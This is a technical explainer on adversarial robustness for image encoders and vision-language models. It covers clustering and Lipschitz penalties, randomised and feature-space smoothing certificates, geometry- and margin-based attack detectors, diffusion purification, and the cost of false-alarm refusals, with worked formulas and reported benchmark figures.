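The objective needs only images, so one could deliberately include rare ones. But it gives no guarantee away from the training images, and $\eta$ can be large even at those images. For example, LLaVA with an adversarially trained CLIP was still vulnerable to most attacks with perturbations of 8/255.

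### Dense clusters

If isolated embeddings are fragile, it seems sensible to move the embeddings of each class closer together. *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) proposed a loss intended to form dense clusters. A simple loss of this kind gives each class $y$ a centre $c_y$ and minimises

$$\tfrac12\,\|g(x)-c_y\|_2^2.$$

Suppose an encoder reduces this loss to zero, so every training image's embedding is at its class's centre, and two centres are 10 apart. Each embedding in those two classes is then 5 from the boundary halfway between the centres. If the encoder stretches some input direction by a factor of 1,000, a perturbation of length 0.005 in that direction can move an embedding to the boundary. The training embeddings are as dense as possible, but the loss constrains the encoder only at the training images.

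RobustBench scores give little reason to rely on clustering alone. *ClusTR* (2020), a clustering-based method, is 91.0% accurate on unaltered images but 0.00% accurate under attack. *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy* reaches 43.5% under attack, slightly below the 44.0% of an early adversarially trained network, which is larger and also more accurate on unaltered images. The leaderboard records only the final score, so it doesn't show how much of the 43.5% is due to the clustering loss.

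Clustering may make regions with sparse training data harder to recognise. Pulling a rare image's embedding into a crowded cluster raises the density around it without adding similar training images, much as feature collapse does.

### Prototype classifiers

Khan and colleagues combined their penalty with a classifier that has a safe radius of its own. It stores one example image, or prototype, for each class and assigns an input to the class whose prototype has the nearest embedding. Let $w^+$ be the nearest prototype of the correct class and $w^-$ the nearest of any other class. The safe radius around the embedding is

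$$\epsilon(x) = \tfrac12\Big(\|g(x)-g(w^-)\|_2 - \|g(x)-g(w^+)\|_2\Big).$$

The radius is half the difference between the two distances because moving the embedding by some distance can bring it that much closer to the wrong prototype and that much farther from the right one. If the embedding is 3 from the wrong prototype and 1 from the right one, the radius is 1.

This guarantee applies only to movements of the embedding, and the radius at the input is again $\epsilon(x)$ divided by the encoder's Lipschitz constant. Without a bound on that constant, no input radius is guaranteed, however far apart the prototypes are. The encoders trained with the penalty have no proven bound either, so Khan and colleagues describe the robustness they measured as empirical.

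On MNIST, the combination kept about 53% accuracy under projected gradient descent with a limit of 0.20, while all the models without the penalty fell to almost zero. Adding the penalty to the prototype classifier raised the average length of the smallest successful perturbation found by a separate attack from 1.57 to 2.93. On Imagenette, the average rose only from 0.387 to 0.414. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.194 with or without the penalty, and a limit of 8/255 allows a perturbation almost nine times that long.

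A prototype classifier without the Lipschitz penalty withstood attacks better than linear classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 and Imagenette encoders, so robustness depends on the classifier as well as the encoder. Part of this difference could be due to how well the attacks work on each kind of classifier. Khan and colleagues used three attacks with one random start each, and mention that AutoAttack has lowered the reported accuracy of 48 out of 49 published defences, in eight cases by more than 30 points. In an early experiment, they accidentally included the Lipschitz penalty in the quantity the attack was meant to increase, which made the model look much more robust than it was.

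### Distance-preserving encoders

The penalties and spectral normalisation limit how far an encoder can push inputs apart. A distance-preserving encoder also has the lower limit that prevents feature collapse. One way to get both is to build the encoder from residual layers, which add their output $f(x)$ to their input. If $f$ has a Lipschitz constant $\alpha$ below 1, the triangle inequality gives

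$$(1-\alpha)\|x-x'\|_2 \;\le\; \|x+f(x)-x'-f(x')\|_2 \;\le\; (1+\alpha)\|x-x'\|_2.$$

Over twelve layers with $\alpha = 0.1$, distances stay between 0.28 and 3.1 times their original size. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the limits are 0.0002 and 130 times, which are too loose to be of much use.

These limits come from the weights, so they also hold where training data is sparse. The embedding of an unfamiliar input stays some distance from those of familiar inputs, and a later step can use that distance to recognise the input as unfamiliar.

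But the lower limit also restricts how robust the encoder can be. With a lower limit of 0.28, a perturbation of length 1.7 has to move the embedding by at least 0.48, even if it is only faint noise. That length is roughly the largest possible on CIFAR-10 when each pixel value can change by up to 8/255. An encoder that ignored the noise would be more stable but would violate the limit. The limit also can't hold everywhere if the encoder reduces 3,072 pixel values to 64 numbers, because some different inputs must then share an embedding. At most, the encoder can preserve distances along the data manifold, which is hard to check where data is sparse.

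### Costs in accuracy and computation

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. The table shows how much less accurate the adversarially trained networks were on unaltered images. The last column includes only pairs with identical architectures.

| Dataset and perturbation limit | Networks | Average loss of accuracy | Average loss, exact matches |
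|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ length 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 7.6 points | 7.9 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 8.5 points | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 38 | 17.5 points | 14.0 points |

At the same perturbation limit, training for robustness reduced accuracy about twice as much on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10. The larger drop could be due to CIFAR-100 having fewer examples per class, but it also has ten times as many classes to confuse.

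In Carmon and colleagues' experiment, where both kinds of training used the same 550,000 images, the robust network was 6.7 points less accurate on unaltered images than the ordinary one. The leading network on RobustBench is only 1.1 points less accurate than the ordinary network listed there, but it learned from hundreds of millions of extra images, which would probably have improved the ordinary network too.

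The other large drawback is the amount of computation. Wang and colleagues' best network trained on 100 million images (2,000 epochs of 50,000), ten times as many as in a 200-epoch run. If every update takes eleven passes instead of one, training takes 110 times as much computation as ordinary training for 200 epochs. The sampled Lipschitz penalty needs much less computation per update, but it slowed learning on Imagenette. After 50 epochs, the penalised encoder had reached about 65% accuracy and the ordinary one about 75%.

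### How far the decision boundary moves

Adversarial training can lower accuracy by moving the boundary between classes away from its best position for unaltered inputs. Morris and colleagues proved a limit on this shift for problems with two classes.

The effect is easiest to see in one dimension. Put class 0 mostly on the left of a line and class 1 mostly on the right, with equal densities at 0, the best boundary without attacks. Near that point, suppose the density of class 0 falls at a rate $b_0$ and that of class 1 rises at a rate $b_1$. An attacker can move any point by $\varepsilon$. With the boundary at $a$, the classifier then fails on class 0 to the right of $a-\varepsilon$ and on class 1 to the left of $a+\varepsilon$. The total is smallest when the densities at those two places are equal, which gives

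$$a = \varepsilon\,\frac{b_0-b_1}{b_0+b_1}.$$

If the densities change at the same rate, the boundary stays where it is. If $b_0$ is three times $b_1$, it moves by $\varepsilon/2$.

In higher dimensions, the shape of the boundary matters too. An attack adds errors among correctly classified points within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary, and a shorter boundary tends to have fewer such points, so adversarial training tends to round off corners. Morris and colleagues prove that the boundary moves by at most $C_1\varepsilon$ if the original is smooth and by at most $C_0\sqrt\varepsilon$ if it has corners, where $C_0$ and $C_1$ don't depend on $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\sqrt\varepsilon$ is 0.1, so corners can move much farther than smooth stretches.

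An earlier bound was proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$, which in 3,072 dimensions is close to 1 for any realistic $\varepsilon$, so the bound gives almost no information. The new exponents don't depend on the dimension, although the constants typically do. In the smooth case, $C_1$ grows in proportion to $d$, so the bound may still be loose for images.

The theorem concerns classifiers that can take any shape, whereas others had proved that robustness and accuracy can be incompatible for linear classifiers. The accuracy losses in Bunzel's comparison may therefore come partly from limited networks and data rather than an unavoidable conflict. But the theorem limits how far the boundary moves without limiting how many inputs end up on the wrong side.

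The result also has little bearing on regions where data is sparse, because its finite-data version requires the density of both classes to stay above some minimum throughout the region. It also requires at least about $\varepsilon^{-Cd}$ examples in $d$ dimensions, with $C$ between 1.5 and 3. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $d = 10$ and $C = 2$, that is $10^{20}$ examples.

Even the version for unlimited data assumes that some data exists everywhere and that one class becomes steadily more common than the other away from the boundary. Between two well-separated classes of photographs, both densities are practically zero, so $b_0$ and $b_1$ in the one-dimensional formula are both zero and the position $a$ is undefined. If the gap is wider than $2\varepsilon$, any boundary at least $\varepsilon$ from both classes makes no errors under attack, and the adversarial objective has the same value for all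 such boundaries.

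## Certificates, detection and repair at the time of use

Retraining a large encoder is expensive, and training can't cover every input users will send, so a system can also deal with perturbations when an input arrives. It can average the model's output over noisy copies of the input, try to undo a perturbation before encoding the input, or refuse to answer if the input looks suspicious.

### Randomised smoothing

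Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into one with a certified radius. The usual version, from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), has four steps:

1. Make many copies of the input and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value.
2. Classify each copy.
3. Return the class that wins the most copies.
4. Compute the radius from how often the winner and the runner-up occurred.

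If noisy copies fall into the winning class with probability $p_A$ and into the runner-up with probability $p_B$, the radius is

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ again converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.25$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, so the radius is $0.125 \times 2.56 = 0.32$.

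This is the safe radius $m/L$ in another form. For any classifier, moving the input by $\delta$ changes $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ by at most $\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$ for each class. The gap of 2.56 can therefore shrink by at most $2/\sigma = 8$ per unit of distance, so it stays positive for shifts smaller than $2.56/8 = 0.32$. After a shift of 0.2, for example, the winning class still has a probability of at least 68%.

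A program has to estimate $p_A$ from a sample, so it uses a lower confidence limit. If all of 100 copies agree, we can be 99.9% confident only that $p_A$ exceeds 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.38 at $\sigma = 0.25$. The radius rises to 0.80 if all of 10,000 copies agree. If the vote is too close to call, the program returns no answer.

These radii are small compared with the noise. In an image with 150,528 values, noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ has a typical length of 97, about 300 times the radius of 0.32. Even a change of 1/255 to every value has a length of 1.5, which is outside the guarantee. More noise would extend the radius if the votes stayed the same, but it also makes the copies harder to classify.

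Smoothing averages away small pockets of error, but it can't move a flat boundary. For a linear score $w \cdot x$, the formula gives a radius of $w \cdot x/\|w\|_2$, the exact distance to the boundary. In the linear example with 10,000 untrained weights, smoothing would certify a radius of about 0.1 and leave the model as fragile as before.

The same result limits the value of adding noise to the embedding instead of the input. Embedding noise takes less computation because the encoder runs only once, but the radius applies around the embedding and does not account for how much the encoder amplifies changes to the input. When a search system compares two documents by inner product, the comparison is linear in the query's embedding, so the system can compute the safe radius exactly from the scores, while noise would only estimate it. Embedding noise can help when the later step is nonlinear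 and has erratic boundaries.

### Smoothing an encoder

An encoder has no classes to vote on, so a smoothed encoder averages the embeddings of the noisy copies:

$$g_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\left[g(x + \varepsilon)\right], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

If every embedding has length 1, this average can't move quickly. Its derivative along a unit vector $u$ is the average of $g(x+\varepsilon)\,(\varepsilon \cdot u)$ divided by $\sigma^2$, and the average size of $\varepsilon \cdot u$ is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$. The smoothed encoder therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most

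$$L = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \approx \frac{0.8}{\sigma}.$$

*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses this bound, which it credits to Pautov and others, to protect a classifier that learns a new task from a few labelled images. It defends against tampering with the labelled images, not with the image to be classified. The classifier embeds ten labelled images per class with CLIP, measures their distances from the new image, and ignores the largest and smallest distances. It also compares the new image with the text of each class name.

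Without smoothing, the guarantee holds under arbitrary changes to a few labelled images. The smoothed version assumes that each change has length at most 0.1. With $\sigma = 1$, such a change moves an embedding by at most 0.08, so the guarantee can cover more tampered images. The table shows the share of test images for which the classifier's prediction was both correct and guaranteed, on five-class tasks.

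| Images | Method | None tampered | 3 tampered | 5 tampered | 7 tampered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered-ImageNet | No smoothing | 98% | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| Tiered-ImageNet | Smoothing | 84% | 42% | 20% | 8% |
| Tiered-ImageNet | Smoothing and denoising | 96% | 74% | 62% | 48% |
| CIFAR-FS | No smoothing | 98% | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-FS | Smoothing | 76% | 44% | 6% | 0% |
| CIFAR-FS | Smoothing and denoising | 68% | 38% | 24% | 6% |

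Noise alone lowered ordinary accuracy by 14 to 22 points. Each figure comes from only 50 test images, so the 8-point drop from denoising on CIFAR-FS amounts to four images. The bound applies to the exact average, but Lai and colleagues estimated that average from 1,000 noisy copies. An average of 1,000 unit vectors can easily be off by 0.03, which isn't negligible compared with 0.08.

The bound on $g_\sigma$ holds at every input, including those in sparse regions, but it limits how far the average embedding moves rather than how much its direction changes. If the noisy copies of an input have very different embeddings, their average is short, and a small shift can change its direction a lot. A shift of 0.08 turns an average of length 0.9 by at most 5 degrees, but it can turn one of length 0.2 by 24 degrees.

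Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, bound the direction instead. Let $s$ be the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the noisy copies and that of the original input, and let $S = (1+s)/2$. As $S$ lies between 0 and 1, the argument for class probabilities applies to it as well. After a perturbation $\delta$, the cosine between the smoothed embedding and the original one is at least

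$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(S) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right) - 1,$$

provided this is positive. If $s = 0.8$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, a perturbation of length 0.25 leaves a cosine of at least 0.57, and the cosine stays above 0.5 up to a length of 0.30.

The outputs of most encoders change too much under noise for this method to certify a useful radius. Xia and colleagues therefore placed a small denoising network before the encoder and a correction network after it, without changing the encoder. The table shows the average perturbation length up to which the cosine similarity provably stays above 0.5.

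| Encoder | Noise $\sigma$ | Encoder alone | With the added networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.25 | 0.118 | 0.267 |
| CLIP | 0.50 | 0.101 | 0.455 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.25 | 0.130 | 0.304 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.50 | 0.134 | 0.514 |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.25 | 0.068 | 0.248 |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.50 | 0.009 | 0.363 |

Doubling the noise would double the radius if the embeddings stayed equally consistent. The radius shrank only for CLIP, because its embeddings of the noisier copies were much less similar to its embedding of the original.

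### A certificate for search

To certify a search result, we need to know how far the query's embedding can turn before another document wins. Let $r$ be the query's safe radius, the smallest over all competing documents. For embeddings of length 1, the top result stays the same as long as the cosine with the original query stays above $\gamma = \sqrt{1 - r^2}$. Xia and colleagues combine this with their bound on the cosine to get a radius at the input:

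$$R = \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(S) - \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1+\gamma}{2}\right)\right).$$

The radius is positive only if the noisy copies' average cosine $s$ exceeds $\gamma$, which is very demanding. In the earlier examples, $s$ would have to exceed 0.987 in the sparse region, where the safe radius was 0.16, and 0.999 in the crowded one, where it was 0.045.

On COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, SigLIP 2 with $\sigma = 0.125$ and the added networks ranked a correct caption first for 67.7% of photographs. The certificate covered a perturbation of length 0.125 for only 32.4% of the photographs, and one of length 0.375 for 4.8%. Xia and colleagues attribute the small certified radii to captions with overlapping meanings, which leave narrow margins. On photographs from 50 ImageNet classes, where a trained classifier had wider margins, CLIP's average certified radius was 0.82 at $\sigma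 = 0.5$, compared with 0.83 for ordinary randomised smoothing.

Certification took 10,000 noisy copies per image. Averaging only eight, for everyday use, raised the time LLaVA took per image from 0.53 to 0.89 seconds. On a ten-class task, an attack that could change each pixel value by up to 16/255 reduced the unprotected model's accuracy to 3.8%, while the protected model scored 87.2%. Such a change can have a length of 24 in a 224 × 224 image, so no certificate supports this result.

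Another experiment suggests caution about such figures. An attack of length 16 on a smoothed CLIP encoder pushed the cosine similarity to the original embedding below 0.5 for more than 99% of images, yet the classifier still labeled about 86% of images correctly. The attack was designed only to move the embedding away from its original position, so one designed to change the classifier's decision could be much more damaging.

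### When the noisy copies are unfamiliar too

Smoothing replaces the model's output for an input with its combined output for many noisy copies of that input, which helps only if the model handles those copies well. Where training data is sparse, the copies may be as poorly covered by it as the original input.

If the system gives the noisy copies many different labels, the certified radius is close to zero or the system returns no answer. If the noise hides the markings that distinguish a rare bird from a common one, the system may label 90% of the copies as the common species. At $\sigma = 0.25$, it would then certify the wrong answer with a radius of 0.32.

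Noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ makes even common photographs unlike the training data. In Xia and colleagues' classification test, it lowered LLaVA's accuracy from 92.4% to 80.4%. Accuracy fell further with two adversarially trained encoders, from 93.4% to 72.8% and from 88.2% to 59.2%. Adversarial training had covered only small perturbations of each image, and the noisy copies were far outside that range.

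Training on noisy images, or denoising the copies first, improves coverage where there are images to learn from. Xia and colleagues trained their added networks on 5,000 images from 50 ImageNet classes and tested them on other images from the same classes. Neither they nor Lai and colleagues compared rare inputs with common ones, so we don't know how much smaller the radii are in sparse regions.

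### Detection by position

A detector leaves the encoder alone and tries to recognise attacked inputs. If attacks push embeddings off the data manifold, an embedding's position relative to clean ones should reveal them. Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDetect*, apply this idea to vision-language models with four scores, each computed from a set of clean reference embeddings:

- The neighbour distance is the average distance to the $k$ nearest reference embeddings.
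- Kernel density estimation places a smooth bump on each reference embedding and averages their heights at the new point.
- The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the point is from the mean, counting each direction in units of its own standard deviation. A shift of 0.1 counts as 10 where the standard deviation is 0.01, but as 0.1 where it is 1.
- Local intrinsic dimension measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance.

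If $r_1, \dots, r_k$ are the distances to the nearest neighbours and $r_{\max}$ is the largest of them, the estimate of local intrinsic dimension is

$$\frac{k}{\log(r_{\max}/r_1) + \dots + \log(r_{\max}/r_k)}.$$

If a point on the manifold has neighbours at distances 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, its estimated local intrinsic dimensionality is 3.3. Moving the point a distance of 1 straight off the manifold changes those distances, by Pythagoras, to 1.12, 1.17, 1.28, 1.35 and 1.41. These are more alike, so the estimate rises to 8.7. Unlike neighbour distance, the estimate wouldn't change if all the distances doubled, so it can distinguish a point off the manifold from one on a thinly populated part of it. In practice this works only if the few neighbours available are close enough to reflect the local shape.

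GeoDetect compares a single score with a threshold, except when it uses local intrinsic dimension, in which case it combines estimates from several layers in a logistic regression. To set the threshold or fit the regression, the defender attacks some clean inputs and uses the results as examples, so performance could depend on the attacks chosen.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues argue that attacked embeddings are, on average, farther from a randomly chosen clean embedding than the original embeddings are. The average squared distance from a point $z$ to the clean embeddings is $\|z - \mu\|_2^2$ plus a constant, where $\mu$ is their mean. For squared distances, the claim therefore means that attacks push embeddings away from the mean on average. This is plausible when an attack pushes an image toward a text, because image and text embeddings occupy different regions. It is less obvious when an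 attack imitates the embedding of another photograph, because the attacked embedding would then have the neighbours of an ordinary photograph.

Earlier density-based detectors generally failed against attackers who knew about them and optimised their perturbations to look normal as well. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues tested GeoDetect against such adaptive attacks and report that it remained reliable.

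### Detection by margin

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, use the classifier's margin instead of the embedding's position. Suppose an attacker changes the predicted class with a perturbation of length at most $\epsilon$. If the list of class scores has Lipschitz constant $L$, the gap between two scores changes by at most $\sqrt{2}L\epsilon$. The attacker uses some of that to close the original margin, so the wrong class's margin satisfies

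$$m_{\text{attacked}} \le \sqrt{2}\,L\,\epsilon - m_{\text{original}}.$$

The original margin is unknown but can't be negative, so a system that refuses every input with a margin of at most $\sqrt{2}L\epsilon$ catches every successful attack within the limit, including adaptive ones. With $L = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, it refuses inputs with margins up to 0.71.

The full guarantee requires a proven bound on $L$. With SortNet, a network whose Lipschitz constant is limited to 1 by design, the detector caught every attack on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 0.5$ but rejected 58.5% of unaltered images. Rejecting images whose certified radius was below 0.5 gave a false-alarm rate of 86%. The two rules are equivalent under the paper's formula for the certified radius, $m/(\sqrt{2}L)$, so the improvement can't come from the new inequality. The two calculations may have used different constants. For example,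 bounding each score separately would give a factor of 2 instead of $\sqrt{2}$.

Ordinary networks have no useful proven bound, so the detector estimates $L$ by attacking the input. It takes up to ten gradient steps within distance $\epsilon$ to reach a point with a lower margin for the predicted class, then computes the slope between the input and that point. With this slope substituted, the simpler of the team's two tests reduces to refusing the input if the attack changes its class.

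This rule can be justified without Lipschitz theory. If someone has changed an image's class by perturbing it by at most $\epsilon$, the original image lies within $\epsilon$ of the perturbed one and has a different class. A perfect search would always find such a point, so an attack can escape detection only if the ten-step search fails. The detector also rejects every unaltered image whose class its search can change. The table gives results for this test.

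| Network and images | Limit $\epsilon$ | Attacks refused | Unaltered images refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 100% | 29.5% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 100% | 92.7% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 0.5 | 98.4% | 29.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.1 | 99.5% | 9.0% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1.0 | 99.8% | 54.8% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.1 | 97.4% | 2.8% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 1.0 | 98.0% | 25.0% |

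These limits are small compared with the perturbations usually allowed in attacks on CIFAR-10, which have a length of up to 1.7. With the ordinary VGG16 network, the detector already refused nearly every input at 0.5. The team's other test, in a version for changes to individual pixel values, refused 80% of unaltered images at 1.5/255. Adversarial training reduced the false alarms by about two-thirds at $\epsilon = 0.5$, so the detector works best on a classifier that is already fairly robust.

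For ordinary networks, the formal guarantee covers an attacked input only if the estimated slope is large enough. The required slope depends on the original image, which a deployed system doesn't have. In an experiment, researchers can calculate what share of attacks the guarantee covered (20% to 43% for this test on ResNet-50), but a user can't tell whether it covers a particular input.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the detector and tried to make the wrong class's margin as large as possible. None of these attacks got past it on CIFAR-10, and at most 2.8% did on ImageNet. These results are encouraging, but the attackers didn't directly try to make the detector's search fail. On ImageNet images, the simpler test took 0.19 seconds, compared with 3.76 seconds for randomised smoothing.

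### Repair with a diffusion model

A system can also try to move an input back towards familiar data before encoding it. Diffusion purification adds Gaussian noise to the image, then removes the noise with a diffusion model. The noise is meant to mask the perturbation, and the diffusion model fills in detail that is likely under the distribution it learned.

Noise hides only perturbations that are short relative to $\sigma$. Given both noise-free images, the best possible test correctly tells a noisy original from a noisy attacked copy with probability $\Phi(\|\delta\|_2/2\sigma)$. With $\sigma = 0.25$, this probability is 73% for a perturbation of length 0.3, not far above guessing. It is 99.9% for a perturbation of length 1.5, so the noisy image still carries clear traces of the attack. Whether purification removes them depends on the diffusion model.

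Xia and colleagues class purification as a defence that has no formal guarantee and remains vulnerable to stronger attacks. Its strength is also easy to overestimate, because an attack may fail against even a weak defence unless it follows gradients through all the denoising steps and averages over the random noise.

Lai and colleagues avoided this problem by denoising each copy inside a smoothed encoder, which keeps the guarantee. Denoising raised ordinary accuracy on Tiered-ImageNet but lowered it on CIFAR-FS, probably because noise with $\sigma = 1$ leaves too little of a 32 × 32 image for the diffusion model to recover the right object. Denoising also increased the running time for ten small tasks on Tiered-ImageNet from 51 to 3,678 seconds.

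A diffusion model learns what is likely from its own training images, so in sparse regions it may turn a rare object into a similar common one. The encoder would then give a stable embedding of the wrong object.

### Refusing to answer

Refusing an input avoids a wrong answer, but most refused inputs may be legitimate. Suppose 100 of 100,000 images are attacks, and the detector refuses 99.5% of attacks and 9% of ordinary images, as it does with ResNet-50 at $\epsilon = 0.1$. It would refuse about 100 attacks and 9,000 ordinary images, so about 99% of its refusals would be false alarms.

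Rare inputs are likely to trigger a disproportionate share of false alarms. A neighbour-distance detector flags inputs with few close neighbours, such as a legitimate photograph of an unusual animal. A margin detector flags inputs near a boundary, and models trained on imbalanced data tend to give rare classes narrower margins. An average can hide this difference. If 5% of unaltered inputs are rare, a system could reject 60% of those and 6.3% of the rest and still report a false-alarm rate of 9%. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues report only averages over all unaltered images.

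Setting a separate threshold for each class can even out false-alarm rates across classes, but it requires enough clean examples of each. If none of 20 clean examples from a rare class triggers the detector, the true false-alarm rate for that class could still be as high as 14% (with 95% confidence). A looser threshold for rare classes also makes attacks on those classes harder to detect.

The harm done by a false alarm depends on how the system handles the inputs it refuses. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest sending refused images to human reviewers in content moderation, asking for a second form of identification in face recognition, and bringing a self-driving car to a safe stop. A reviewer can still recognise an unusual animal, but a car that stops for every unfamiliar object could itself be a hazard.
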